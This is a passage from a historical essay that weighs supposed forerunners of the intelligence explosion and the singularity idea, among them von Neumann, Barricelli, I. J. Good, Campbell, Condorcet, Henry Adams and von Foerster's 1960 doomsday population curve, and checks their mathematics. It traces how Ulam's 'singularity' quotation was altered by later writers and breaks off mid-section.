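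It is less clear what would explode. In the basic design, the parent gives its offspring the last copy of the tape and cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out that if the copier makes three copies rather than two, the parent can keep one, so one fertile machine becomes two. After 20 rounds of doubling there would be more than a million. This explosion in numbers would happen even if every round took as long as the last. Von Neumann also discussed rising complexity, but he gave no reason why a more complicated machine would build its successor faster. It might well be slower, since it would have a longer tape to read and more parts to find.

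### Whether complexity means intelligence

Von Neumann defined "complication" as "effectivity in complication, or the potentiality to do things", not simply as a count of parts. He said that an object is highly complex if it can do very difficult and involved things. A machine that could prove hard theorems would presumably qualify, so his idea covers intelligence, but it also covers much else, such as an automatic factory that makes intricate goods without understanding them. He also said that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it, and that his claims would stay vague until somebody did.

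Von Neumann was not predicting that machines would soon overtake people. In the fourth Illinois lecture, he compared the brain's neurons, about ten billion, with the 5,000 vacuum tubes of a computer, a two-million-fold difference. He thought it quite possible that engineers were "not too far from the limits of complication" they could reach without fundamental new insights into information. He added that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

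Von Neumann imagined the changes to the tape as accidents. If a random change alters one of the three basic units, the machine usually fails to reproduce properly. If it alters the part of the tape that describes those units, the machine produces sterile offspring. But if it alters the plans for D, the offspring has a different device, D′, and passes it on. He compared this to mutation in living things, where most changes are also fatal and a few are heritable. *From Idea to Reality* points out that he was interested in evolution as a way to produce machines that could solve difficult problems.

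Random changes to the tape could improve von Neumann's machines through evolution, whereas Good's argument needs design. When a designer produces a better designer, the next round of design may go better or faster. But a random change to the tape of a very capable machine is no more likely to be useful than one to the tape of a simple machine, and it is probably less likely, because there is more to break. Von Neumann's design would contain Good's loop if D were a machine that could work out improved plans and write them on the tape. He allowed D to be anything, but he did not suggest this, and a historian who adds it is reading Good's idea back into von Neumann's work.

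He did plan to return to the subject. A manuscript he began in 1952 lists five questions, the last of which is whether machines building machines could progress from simple and inefficient types to more complicated and efficient ones. He promised to answer the middle three, as Turing had already settled the first. He wrote that the last needed a clearer formulation, particularly of what "efficiency" meant. The section on evolution is no more than a page long, and he seems to have put the manuscript aside in 1953.

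By then von Neumann had replaced the floating parts with a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), Burks explains that the moving parts had made the rules very complicated without revealing much about chemistry or logic. Ulam suggested the grid while he and von Neumann were discussing the earlier model. So the two friends did talk about machines that build machines, which makes it a little more plausible that Ulam had such machines in mind when he wrote about accelerating technology.

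### Evolution inside a computer

Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian researcher whom histories of the singularity seldom mention, ran experiments in artificial evolution on a computer. *From Idea to Reality* calls him the first person to do so. In 1953 he joined von Neumann's group in Princeton as a visitor and worked at night on its new machine, which ran defence calculations during the day.

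Barricelli's world was a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. In his first trials, done by hand on graph paper, a 3 copied itself three squares away, and when two copies landed in the same square, a different number appeared there. So the numbers could reproduce and mutate. They adapted for a while, then settled into a stable state, and Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

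He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another one nearby. Groups of numbers formed that copied themselves as a whole, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. In 1959 and 1960, on a faster computer in New York, he used a simple game called Tac Tix to decide which of two competing groups got a square, with part of each group read as its strategy. In several runs, more of the groups came to play with at least some skill. But the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that stopped its hosts from improving further.

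Barricelli's programs did get better without a programmer improving them, but their progress tended to stall, and they did not surpass people or design anything. His work is at most an adumbration, or faint foreshadowing, of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It is also some evidence that reproduction and mutation alone don't produce runaway improvement, although his computers were tiny and he had chosen the game in advance.

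*From Idea to Reality* also covers Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson, who published early work on physical self-reproducing devices, and mentions what the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought about such machines. The chapter distinguishes machines that only copy themselves from those that can evolve and those that can also manufacture other things. Von Neumann's design can do all three. None of these abilities requires a machine to work out a better design for itself, so the long history of self-reproducing machines does not necessarily show that anyone foresaw an intelligence explosion.

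### Why the lectures are a better source than Ulam

Von Neumann's lectures fail the first part of the four-part test because he did not say that machines would surpass human intellect. They at least half meet the second, since his machines build better ones, though the designs come from either chance or an outside programmer. On the third, he used the word "explosive" and described a threshold, but he did not describe one round of improvement speeding up the next. The lectures fail the fourth part because he did not discuss whether people could control or predict the result.

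This barely qualifies as an anticipation on Merton's scale. Von Neumann and Good both described machines that build machines better than themselves, but von Neumann drew conclusions about the logic of life, while Good drew conclusions about the future of humanity. A strict reader could call it an adumbration instead, because none of von Neumann's machines designs anything. Either way, it is much closer to Good's idea than the singularity remark is.

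Historians of the singularity nevertheless tend to quote the remark. Muehlhauser instead lists the 1948 and 1949 passages in his timeline as a precursor to the intelligence explosion, and writes that von Neumann "came very close" to it in the second. Vinge, by contrast, quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of "normal progress" rather than superhuman intellect. That was a fair comment on the sentence but would be harder to make about the lectures.

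The lectures are awkward to use in a list of forerunners. They do not contain the word "singularity", and the passage makes little sense without an explanation of what degenerates below the critical size. They were also published a year after Good's paper. The general idea had already appeared in the 1951 publication and in a 1955 popular article by the mathematician John Kemeny, so Good could have known of it. In 1959 he cited a different paper by von Neumann, on how to get reliable results from unreliable components.

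### Good's report of 1959

Good first set out the intelligence explosion near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The report, which IBM printed in June 1959, is based on a lecture at one of the company's laboratories on 17 December 1958. Most of it is about the brain and the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to recognise shapes through randomly connected artificial neurons. Good liked the project but was unimpressed by the mathematics. He reported that Rosenblatt had replaced his earlier results with new ones, then said these were wrong too.

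Toward the end, Good considered how much money to spend on artificial brains, which depends on how likely they are to work. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would develop "a really useful" one within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which gives a date between roughly 1972 and 1989.

The number of neurons in the brain counted against this guess. In its favour, Good expected electronic components to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also thought that natural evolution was "extremely wasteful and blind", while people could direct their own selection intelligently. Von Neumann had relied on blind change, which Good wanted to avoid.

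On the next page, Good supposed that someone had built a machine that was "good enough", for perhaps $100 million. Its owners could then use it for "designing an even better machine", and at this point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. This might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

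Good then added a point about timing that his better-known 1965 paragraph lacks. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, which could already do a little of it. He expected this work to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

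Von Neumann had used the phrase "critical size" too, and Turing had written about minds that went "supercritical", like an atomic pile. All three were using the language of nuclear physics, which any scientist in the 1950s knew, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that Good borrowed the idea. They also applied this language to different things: Turing to ideas, von Neumann to the complexity of machines that build machines, and Good to the usefulness of an artificial brain.

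Another passage in the report could have supported the argument, but Good did not connect the two. He defined learning as changing a procedure based on experience so that it tends to work better. The method for making these changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and a machine that improves this method is doing type II learning, "and so on". That comes close to defining self-improvement at every level. The explosion he described eight pages later needs some such mechanism, but there he wrote only that a machine would design a better one.

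The 1959 report meets all four parts of the test at least as well as the 1965 paper. Good did not explicitly say that the machines would be cleverer than people, but he gave them every problem in science and technology to solve, and they design their successors. The word "explosion" and the very short transition cover the third part, though he again stated no rates. The possibility of extermination covers the fourth. In Merton's terms this is a prediscovery, by the same man, six years before the date most histories give.

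Muehlhauser (2016), a later study of past AI forecasts, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon as saying in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". So by the time Good wrote, a respectable scientist could predict machines as clever as people, or cleverer. But in these quotations, neither Simon nor Minsky went on to ask what such machines would do if somebody set them to designing machines.

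### The baby Newton, and what the 1965 paper added

Good returned to the idea in 1962, in a piece on the social implications of artificial intelligence that Muehlhauser quotes at length. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form, so Good reasoned that most of the difficulty lay in the earlier stages. He concluded that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby, for many times the money. A machine equal to a baby Newton, or better, would then cost only a small percentage more.

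The owners could then educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. Von Neumann's constructor also has a description of itself, but it reproduces by following the tape without understanding it. Good's machine has to understand its description well enough to design a better machine.

| Year | The first machine | What it does | What follows | When |
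|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | One that is "good enough" | Designs a better machine | An "explosion" | About 1972 to 1989, for a useful artificial brain |
| 1962 | An artificial baby Newton, or better | Learns how it works, then designs a larger and more economical machine | An "explosive development in science" | 1978 |
| 1965 | One that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Designs better machines | An "intelligence explosion" | Probably before 2001 |

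In 1962 Good estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7, give or take 1, in dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, so he was less confident about the price than the formula might suggest.

The 1965 paper added the name "intelligence explosion", the remark about the last invention, and a definition of an ultraintelligent machine that made the argument look like a proof. The definition specifies what a machine must be able to do, which Good had not explained in 1959.

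But the definition is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was better than people only at designing machines could start the same process. The rougher 1959 version is stronger on this point because it assumes less.

Good also changed the safeguard. The machine of 1959 was to have the aim of serving people, which its makers would presumably give it. In the 1965 paragraph he replaced this aim with the condition about docility, and he left out the choice between Utopia and extermination and the danger of a short transition. Readers who know only that paragraph have therefore missed some of his most practical thoughts.

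Muehlhauser reports that in 1970 I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. That central guess was some fifteen years later than the one in his first report, eleven years before. He was wrong to expect such a machine in the twentieth century, but the argument is still his.

### Machines that build machines in fiction

In 1965 Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and he added, in the paragraph that flyingpenguin reproduces, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He named no story there, but the remark shows that he believed novelists had made the point before most scientists, and at least one magazine writer had.

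John W. Campbell, who later became the most influential editor in American science fiction, published "The Last Evolution" in *Amazing Stories* in 1932. The story is set in a distant future where thinking machines do all the necessary work. Invaders from another star wipe out the human race. The machines keep fighting and design better machines and, eventually, beings of pure force that defeat the invaders.

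Campbell's story clearly meets the first two parts of the test, a generation before Good's first report. It is weaker on the third, because the plot doesn't depend on each new design shortening the work on the next. Successive machines could improve at any pace, and here they hurry because of the war. The story meets the fourth part in an odd way, since the outcome is beyond human control only because the invaders have killed everyone. The machines never turn on their makers. On Merton's scale the story is an anticipation, and a closer one than von Neumann's lectures, because its machines do real design work. However, von Neumann explained how a machine could build a better one, which Campbell did not have to do.

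Muehlhauser's timeline mentions Campbell only in a cross-reference, under Butler's letter about machines taking over. That gives Campbell too little credit, because he wrote about machines that design their successors, which Butler did not. The better-known robot stories of the time are further from Good's idea. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), also on the timeline, robots grow in power and intelligence and kill all but one human. The play meets the first and fourth parts of the test, so it is an adumbration, like most stories of a revolt by machines.

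Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) has no intelligence explosion either, but it is relevant to the remedy Good proposed in 1959 because its machines already aim to serve human beings. Their orders are "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they carry them out by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

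## Curves of accelerating history: Condorcet, Adams and von Foerster

Unlike Good, who described an explosion without drawing a curve for it, other supposed forerunners drew a curve or gave a formula for one but left out thinking machines. Condorcet published a theory of voting in 1785. Henry Adams finished an essay on the phases of history on New Year's Day 1909. In 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a forecast of world population. Later writers have found a singularity in all three works. Whether they are right depends first on the shape of each curve.

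### Three shapes of growth

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Growth toward a ceiling slows as it gets close, and the ceiling is called a horizontal asymptote. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is much rarer. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the date when that period ends is called a vertical asymptote.

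Here are three quantities that all start at 1:

| Year | Doubles every 10 years | Halves its distance from a ceiling of 10 every 10 years | Reaches infinity in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 16 | 9.4 | 5 |
| 49 | 30 | 9.7 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 32 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 50 | 32 | 9.7 | no value |

The last column is 50/(50 − t), where t is the year, and its graph is a hyperbola. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and all of them together take 50. A quantity grows this way when its speed of growth is proportional to its square. When it doubles, it grows four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time even though it adds twice as much.

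In year 40 the hyperbola is still far below the exponential curve, so a forecaster who looks only at the size of a quantity can easily mistake one for the other. No real quantity can become infinite, so anything that follows a hyperbola must stop following it before the final date, and the formula can't be used to predict when.

### Condorcet's voters

Prasad (2019) argued in the *AI Magazine* article *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The model is the jury theorem from Condorcet's 1785 work on voting. It describes a group deciding whether a statement is true, in which each member judges independently and has the same chance of being right, above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group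 grows.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. So the majority is right with probability 0.648, a little better than one voter alone. This probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101.

As voters are added, the chance of a correct answer rises towards a limit of 1, which Prasad calls "Condorcet's singularity". The curve flattens as it nears that limit, whereas the curve of an explosion gets steeper. The first hundred extra voters raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.38, and everyone else on Earth could add only another 0.02.

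Knowledge can keep growing after accuracy reaches its maximum, since a society that answers every question correctly can go on to harder ones. The theorem does not describe this growth, because it covers a yes-or-no question that somebody has already thought of, and adding voters does not produce a better question.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. And if all the voters copy their opinion from the same newspaper, their majority is no more reliable than one voter. Condorcet took these conditions seriously, and Prasad uses them to explain much of Condorcet's politics. Condorcet wanted schooling for everyone, which would make each voter more reliable, and votes for everyone regardless of race, class or sex, which would make the group larger. He preferred voting by post to large meetings because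 meetings lead to factions, whose members stop judging independently.

Prasad's argument from the feedback between education and science is better. A group that judges more accurately can improve its schools, which makes its members more reliable, and its medicine, which makes them more numerous. Both changes then improve its judgement further. Condorcet himself described part of this loop in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, writing that progress in the sciences ensures progress in education, "which in turn advances that of the sciences". He observed that an ordinary pupil leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Isaac Newton had, and thought later generations could overtake their own geniuses in the same way.

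This feedback is real and could be powerful at first, but if the theorem drives the loop, the effect weakens as voters become more accurate. In a group of 101, raising each voter's accuracy from 51% to 55% raises the majority's from about 58% to about 84%. Raising each voter's accuracy from 65% to 69% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the majority's, because the majority is already almost certain to be right.

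It is also doubtful that Condorcet meant the theorem to drive it. He wrote the *Sketch* almost a decade after the work on voting, while hiding from arrest during the Terror. He called it an outline and promised that a larger work would supply "further developments and proofs", but he died in prison in 1794 before he could write them. The passages that Prasad quotes from the *Sketch* are about education, medicine and the human body, not voting. Prasad joined the two himself, though he may be right about how Condorcet would have done it.

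Some of those passages do sound modern. Condorcet expected the average human life to keep getting longer. He also asked whether education, by perfecting people's intellectual and moral faculties, might improve the physical constitution they depend on. If so, intelligence would improve its own physical basis, much as in Good's argument, but over generations of people rather than machines.

Prasad can call this an intelligence explosion because he defines the term broadly, as "roughly the hypothesis that accelerating knowledge and technological growth radically changes humanity". In a note, he says he is concerned with a family of hypotheses rather than any particular one. None of them has to involve a machine. By this definition Condorcet had the idea, but so did anyone who expected schools and printing presses to transform human life at an increasing rate. Prasad gives the name of Good's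 much narrower idea to what Yudkowsky called accelerating change.

Condorcet fails the first two parts of the four-part test because he described neither superhuman machines nor machines that design other machines. He partly meets the third with his loop between science and education. He does not meet the fourth, because he saw progress as something people could promote and had good reason to hope for. He only faintly anticipated the intelligence explosion, but he made a strong early statement of accelerating change more than a century before Adams.

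Later writers did not get the idea from him either. Prasad says that Kurzweil arrived at the same predictions independently, and that most of Condorcet's writings still have no English translation. Condorcet's best-documented influence on this subject was on an opponent, Malthus, who wrote his essay on population partly to answer the *Sketch* and argued that human numbers would always press against the food supply.

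### Adams's square roots

Henry Adams borrowed his mathematics from physics. The physicist Willard Gibbs worked out the conditions under which a substance changes phase, as when ice melts or water boils. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) treated human thought as a substance that changes phase in the same way. A Religious Phase had lasted from the beginnings of human thought until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes began a Mechanical Phase. An Electric Phase would come next, and then an Ethereal one, named after the ether that physicists supposed to fill space.

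Adams needed a law for how fast thought moves through these phases. He first compared it to a comet falling toward the sun, which speeds up as the pull of gravity gets stronger. He found the comet much too slow, because he estimated that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold during the nineteenth century, or doubled ten times. The comparison would also have meant that humanity had already rounded the sun and was on its way back out.

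So Adams turned to what he called the electric "law of squares", and supposed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the previous phase's. Starting from 6, this gives 36 for the Religious Phase and 1,296 for the Mechanical. The figure for the twentieth century is about 1.7 million, which Adams described as equivalent to "a straight line to infinity".

He then applied the same rule in reverse to get the length of each phase, taking square roots instead of squares:

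1. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. (The Religious Phase before it therefore lasted 300², or 90,000 years.)
2. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which Adams gave as about 17½, and end in 1917.
3. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5 years, or about 4, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might go on for another hundred years, which would make it 400 years long and end it in 2000. The Electric Phase would then last 20 years and the Ethereal about 4½, so thought would reach its limit in about 2025. He called the difference to the last term "negligible", and its length does change by only a few months, but its date moves by more than a century.

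There are more serious problems with the arithmetic. The answer depends on the unit of time:

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 300 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Centuries | 3 | 1.73 centuries, or 173 years | 1.32 centuries, or 132 years | about 2205 |
| Months | 3,600 | 60 months, or 5 years | 7.7 months | 1905 |

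A law that halved each phase would not have this problem, since half of 300 years is the same length of time as half of 3 centuries. But √300 years and √3 centuries are different lengths, and there is no historical reason to prefer either unit. Adams counted in years and got a date twelve years after he wrote. If he had counted in months, the same rule would have put the limit of thought at a date before he wrote.

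The series also has no natural end. Taking square roots repeatedly from 300 gives 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and so on, approaching 1. If the rule continued, thought would eventually enter a new phase about once a year, forever. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many intervals that add up to a finite time, but these would add up to an infinite time. Adams got an end date only by stopping after the Ethereal Phase.

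His speeds have the same weakness. Repeated squaring makes a number like 6 grow very fast, but the result is still finite after any number of steps. Adams said the starting value could be a number "of any sort", but 1 squared is 1, so a history that started there would never speed up, and one that started at ½ would slow down. His figure for the nineteenth century, ten doublings in a hundred years, is ordinary exponential growth.

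On the web page *Philosophy and the Singularity*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart calls Adams "probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity". Steinhart (2013) also thinks that *The Rule of Phase* almost certainly contains the first picture of history as a curve approaching a vertical asymptote. The second claim may well be right. Adams printed a curve that he described as running off "to the infinite in almost straight lines at either end", first nearly flat and then nearly upright. It looks like a hyperbola, though the numbers do not produce one.

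The claim about the idea is harder to accept. Steinhart uses "singularity" for an ideal limit at infinity, a vertical asymptote, or the point where a curve becomes steeper than a certain slope. The last depends on the graph's scale, since stretching an axis changes the slope. He also calls Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* "perhaps the first singularitarian philosophy", because in it the human spirit climbs toward absolute knowledge. He says Adams was almost certainly the first to write about history as a self-accelerating technological process, but Butler had already described such a process in the 1860s and 1870s.

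Adams also deserves credit for an idea that Steinhart does not mention. He imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago trying to foresee the next phase of its development. The ape would have wished to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, because those were improvements on what it knew, but it "could have felt no conscious wish to become a mathematician". If somebody had shown it the human future, it might have seen only a few pages about an impoverished way of life. This is close to Vinge's event horizon, beyond which a lesser mind cannot foresee what a greater one will want. Adams did not have thinking machines in mind, though. He treated the dynamo, the electrical generator that fascinated him, as a source of power and a metaphor for nature's attraction.

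Adams therefore fails the first two parts of the four-part test. He comes nearer to the third, because he wrote that each force people captured from nature strengthened the attraction that drew them to capture more. For the fourth, he offered two possible endings: thought might settle into a long stationary period, or it might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as "the change of water to vapor, of the worm to the butterfly". The second ending is beyond prediction, but a long stationary period hardly resembles a singularity.

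### Whether Adams was joking

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Adams's scientific essays. Burich (1991) writes in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis* that historians since the 1950s had tended to treat them as an outburst by a disappointed patrician, or had dismissed them as "the prattlings of an aging cynic". He thinks they did so too easily, but he also says that Adams's love of paradox and habit of writing about himself in the third person obscured what he was trying to do. James (1987) suggested that Adams's gloomy predictions came from a religious way of thinking, though Adams would have insisted that they were scientific.

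Adams's tone does not settle the matter. He could be very funny about science. After visiting the Paris Exposition of 1900, he told a friend that he had sat for hours by the great dynamos, asking them "with infinite courtesy" where in Hell they were going. *The Rule of Phase* has some of the same humor. Adams remarked that 90,000 years for the Religious Phase "might not exactly suit a physicist's views", and said of the year 1921, "It may well be!" He attributed most of the reasoning to an imaginary "physicist-historian" and described himself as an ignorant student who could only guess at what an expert would do.

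However, Adams had been working on the problem privately for years. Burich reports that in 1900 he reckoned history had changed direction every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890, which made 1920 the next date. But he thought coal, iron and steam had changed the world so much that the sequence had broken down, and wrote that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity".

Burich explains that mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The term is his rather than Adams's, and he doubts that Adams, who admitted he lacked mathematical training, understood what it implied. Burich also thinks Adams used physics to show that history is a series of breaks that nobody can predict from what came before. This reading undermines the theory as a forecast and suggests that the date, which Adams worked out to the nearest year, was not his main point.

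Adams was most likely serious about the acceleration and much less so about the dates. He wrote that if one formula failed to fit the facts, it was up to the physicist to try another. That is a sensible attitude to a first attempt, and it would be unfair to hold him to 1921. For the same reason, a historian cannot cite the calculation as a firm prediction.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster's curve has a vertical asymptote, unlike Condorcet's and Adams's. He and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* on 4 November 1960 as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

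Von Foerster and his colleagues began with a population's growth rate per member. If that rate is constant, the population grows exponentially. In most species the rate falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first and then level off in an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate, and so can form one great coalition against nature in which a larger population improves technology and better technology supports a larger population. The growth rate per person would then rise with the population.

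If this rate is proportional to the population, the total grows in proportion to its own square and follows a hyperbola. The authors left the exact relationship open and fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula gives a world population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, which is the middle of November 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, and the population in the formula becomes infinite on that date.

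They called this point an "interesting singularity", applying the word in print to a date in human history only two years after Ulam's article. But their singularity is a point where the number of people becomes infinite, and it is close to a simple pole, not the essential singularity of Ulam's report.

The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Alice Gibbs of *Newsweek* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). The paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, from 2021 to 2032.

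The paper contains many other jokes. Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backward, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper's most famous line says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death but "will be squeezed to death". *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern 2026), a historian's study of von Foerster's papers, reports that the original wording was "choke". MacEachern also notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and kept a straight face in public so well that he fooled himself. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it quickly when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

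Probably few people took the infinity literally. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in it. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, called it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha wrote that von Foerster wanted to show that models with a stable population were hopeless, and that people should limit their numbers before the planet did it for them. The paper proposed a control mechanism for this, called a "peoplo-stat". MacEachern thinks the intention behind the paper is still not fully clear, partly because von Foerster never wrote about human population again after the exchanges it provoked. The paper therefore combines a real argument and a real fit to the data with a conclusion that von Foerster and his coauthors knew was impossible.

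### How the curve fared

The forecast did well for a surprisingly long time. In the table, the formula's figures are for the start of each year, and the actual ones are those given by Hart (2026), in *News just in*, and, for 1960, by Gibbs:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1926 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
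| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |

In 1974 the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. A list of follow-ups on the website of the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes a 1975 article in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. MacEachern told *Newsweek* that the formula began to lose accuracy in about 1993. These statements are compatible because the actual population had been above the curve, which was just then overtaking it.

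Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. According to the formula, the doubling time should have fallen to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025. Instead, as Hart notes, population took 48 years to go from 2 billion to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion. Exponential growth produces equal doubling times like these, and growth has since slowed further. The best estimates now have population peaking at about 10.3 billion toward the end of this century.

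So the population stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola almost as soon as he published it, but the totals did not show this for thirty years. People who checked them in 1975 and 1987 found reassuring agreement with the formula, although it had already failed. A good fit to the past could not distinguish a curve that was about to shoot up from one that was about to level off, which is a warning to anyone who predicts a singularity from a graph.

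Even the fit to the past may have been partly luck. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population grew exponentially, and very slowly, until around 1700, when hyperbolic growth began. That leaves about 260 years of hyperbolic growth before von Foerster's paper, rather than two thousand. Extending the hyperbolic stage forward gives a singularity in 2030, which is close to von Foerster's date and no more likely to happen.

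When the day came, most of the commentary was cheerful. Hart, whom the BBC had asked about the end of the world, congratulated humanity on surviving. Cohen was more critical and told *Newsweek* that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula but unfair to the paper, in which von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little more than two children per family. By Hart's figures, births have since fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year, and the average woman now has 2.2 children instead of five. Von Foerster and his co-authors expected this to be extraordinarily difficult to arrange, but it happened mostly through the decisions of individual families, and nobody built a peoplo-stat.

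Population is a poor stand-in for intelligence, and the paper doesn't discuss machines, so it fails the first two parts of the four-part test. It also fails the fourth, because von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people could control their own numbers. But it meets the third part better than anything else written before 1965, including Good's work, which gave no rates. Von Foerster and his colleagues stated how the growth rate depends on the size of the population, and showed that if the rate rises with population in the way they assumed, even very weakly, the curve becomes infinite at a finite date.

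The same mathematics would apply to machines that improve machines, with capability in place of population, and would raise the same doubt about whether the rate keeps rising. The paper does not make that substitution. On Merton's scale it is an adumbration of Good's idea, with an unusually exact account of one part of it. It cannot have been Good's source, because he had already described his explosion in 1959.

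The closeness of Adams's date, 2025, to von Foerster's, 2026, does not show that they foresaw the same event. Their methods were unrelated. Adams added a century to the Mechanical Phase and took two successive square roots, while von Foerster fitted a curve to population estimates. Adams's date also depends on his unit of time, and measuring the lengthened phase in centuries instead of years would have moved it to about 2341.

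## How the quotations changed as later writers copied them

Modern histories of the singularity usually give each forerunner a sentence or two, and some of those sentences have changed since they first appeared. The one about an "essential singularity" has changed the most. Ulam wrote it in 1958 as a summary of a conversation. Between 1993 and 2026, other writers turned it into a quotation from von Neumann and gave it new dates and meanings.

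### Vinge's version of 1993

Vinge's essay did the most to establish the term "singularity." In one version of it, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" the sentence. He quoted the sentence in full, so readers could see that Ulam was describing a conversation.

Vinge introduced von Neumann as one of the "very few" who saw the singularity coming in the 1950s, but immediately warned readers that he might not have. "It appears he is thinking of normal progress," Vinge wrote, "not the creation of superhuman intellect." This was a serious reservation, because Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of superhuman intellect.

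Vinge made one mistake, which was to write that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam was paraphrasing, so his account doesn't show which words von Neumann used. Ulam may well have supplied the term himself, in which case there is no evidence that von Neumann ever used it. Later writers mostly repeated this part of Vinge's comment and left out the rest.

Vinge also quoted the sentence without the surrounding sentences, so his readers did not learn that Ulam went on to describe von Neumann's taste for ironic remarks in mathematical language. Later writers generally left out this description too.

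### Four missing words

Ulam's sentence opens with "One conversation centered on", so its subject is the conversation. The singularity comes later, in a clause that begins "which gives the appearance". Without the first four words, the sentence is incomplete, and writers who dropped them have repaired it in different ways.

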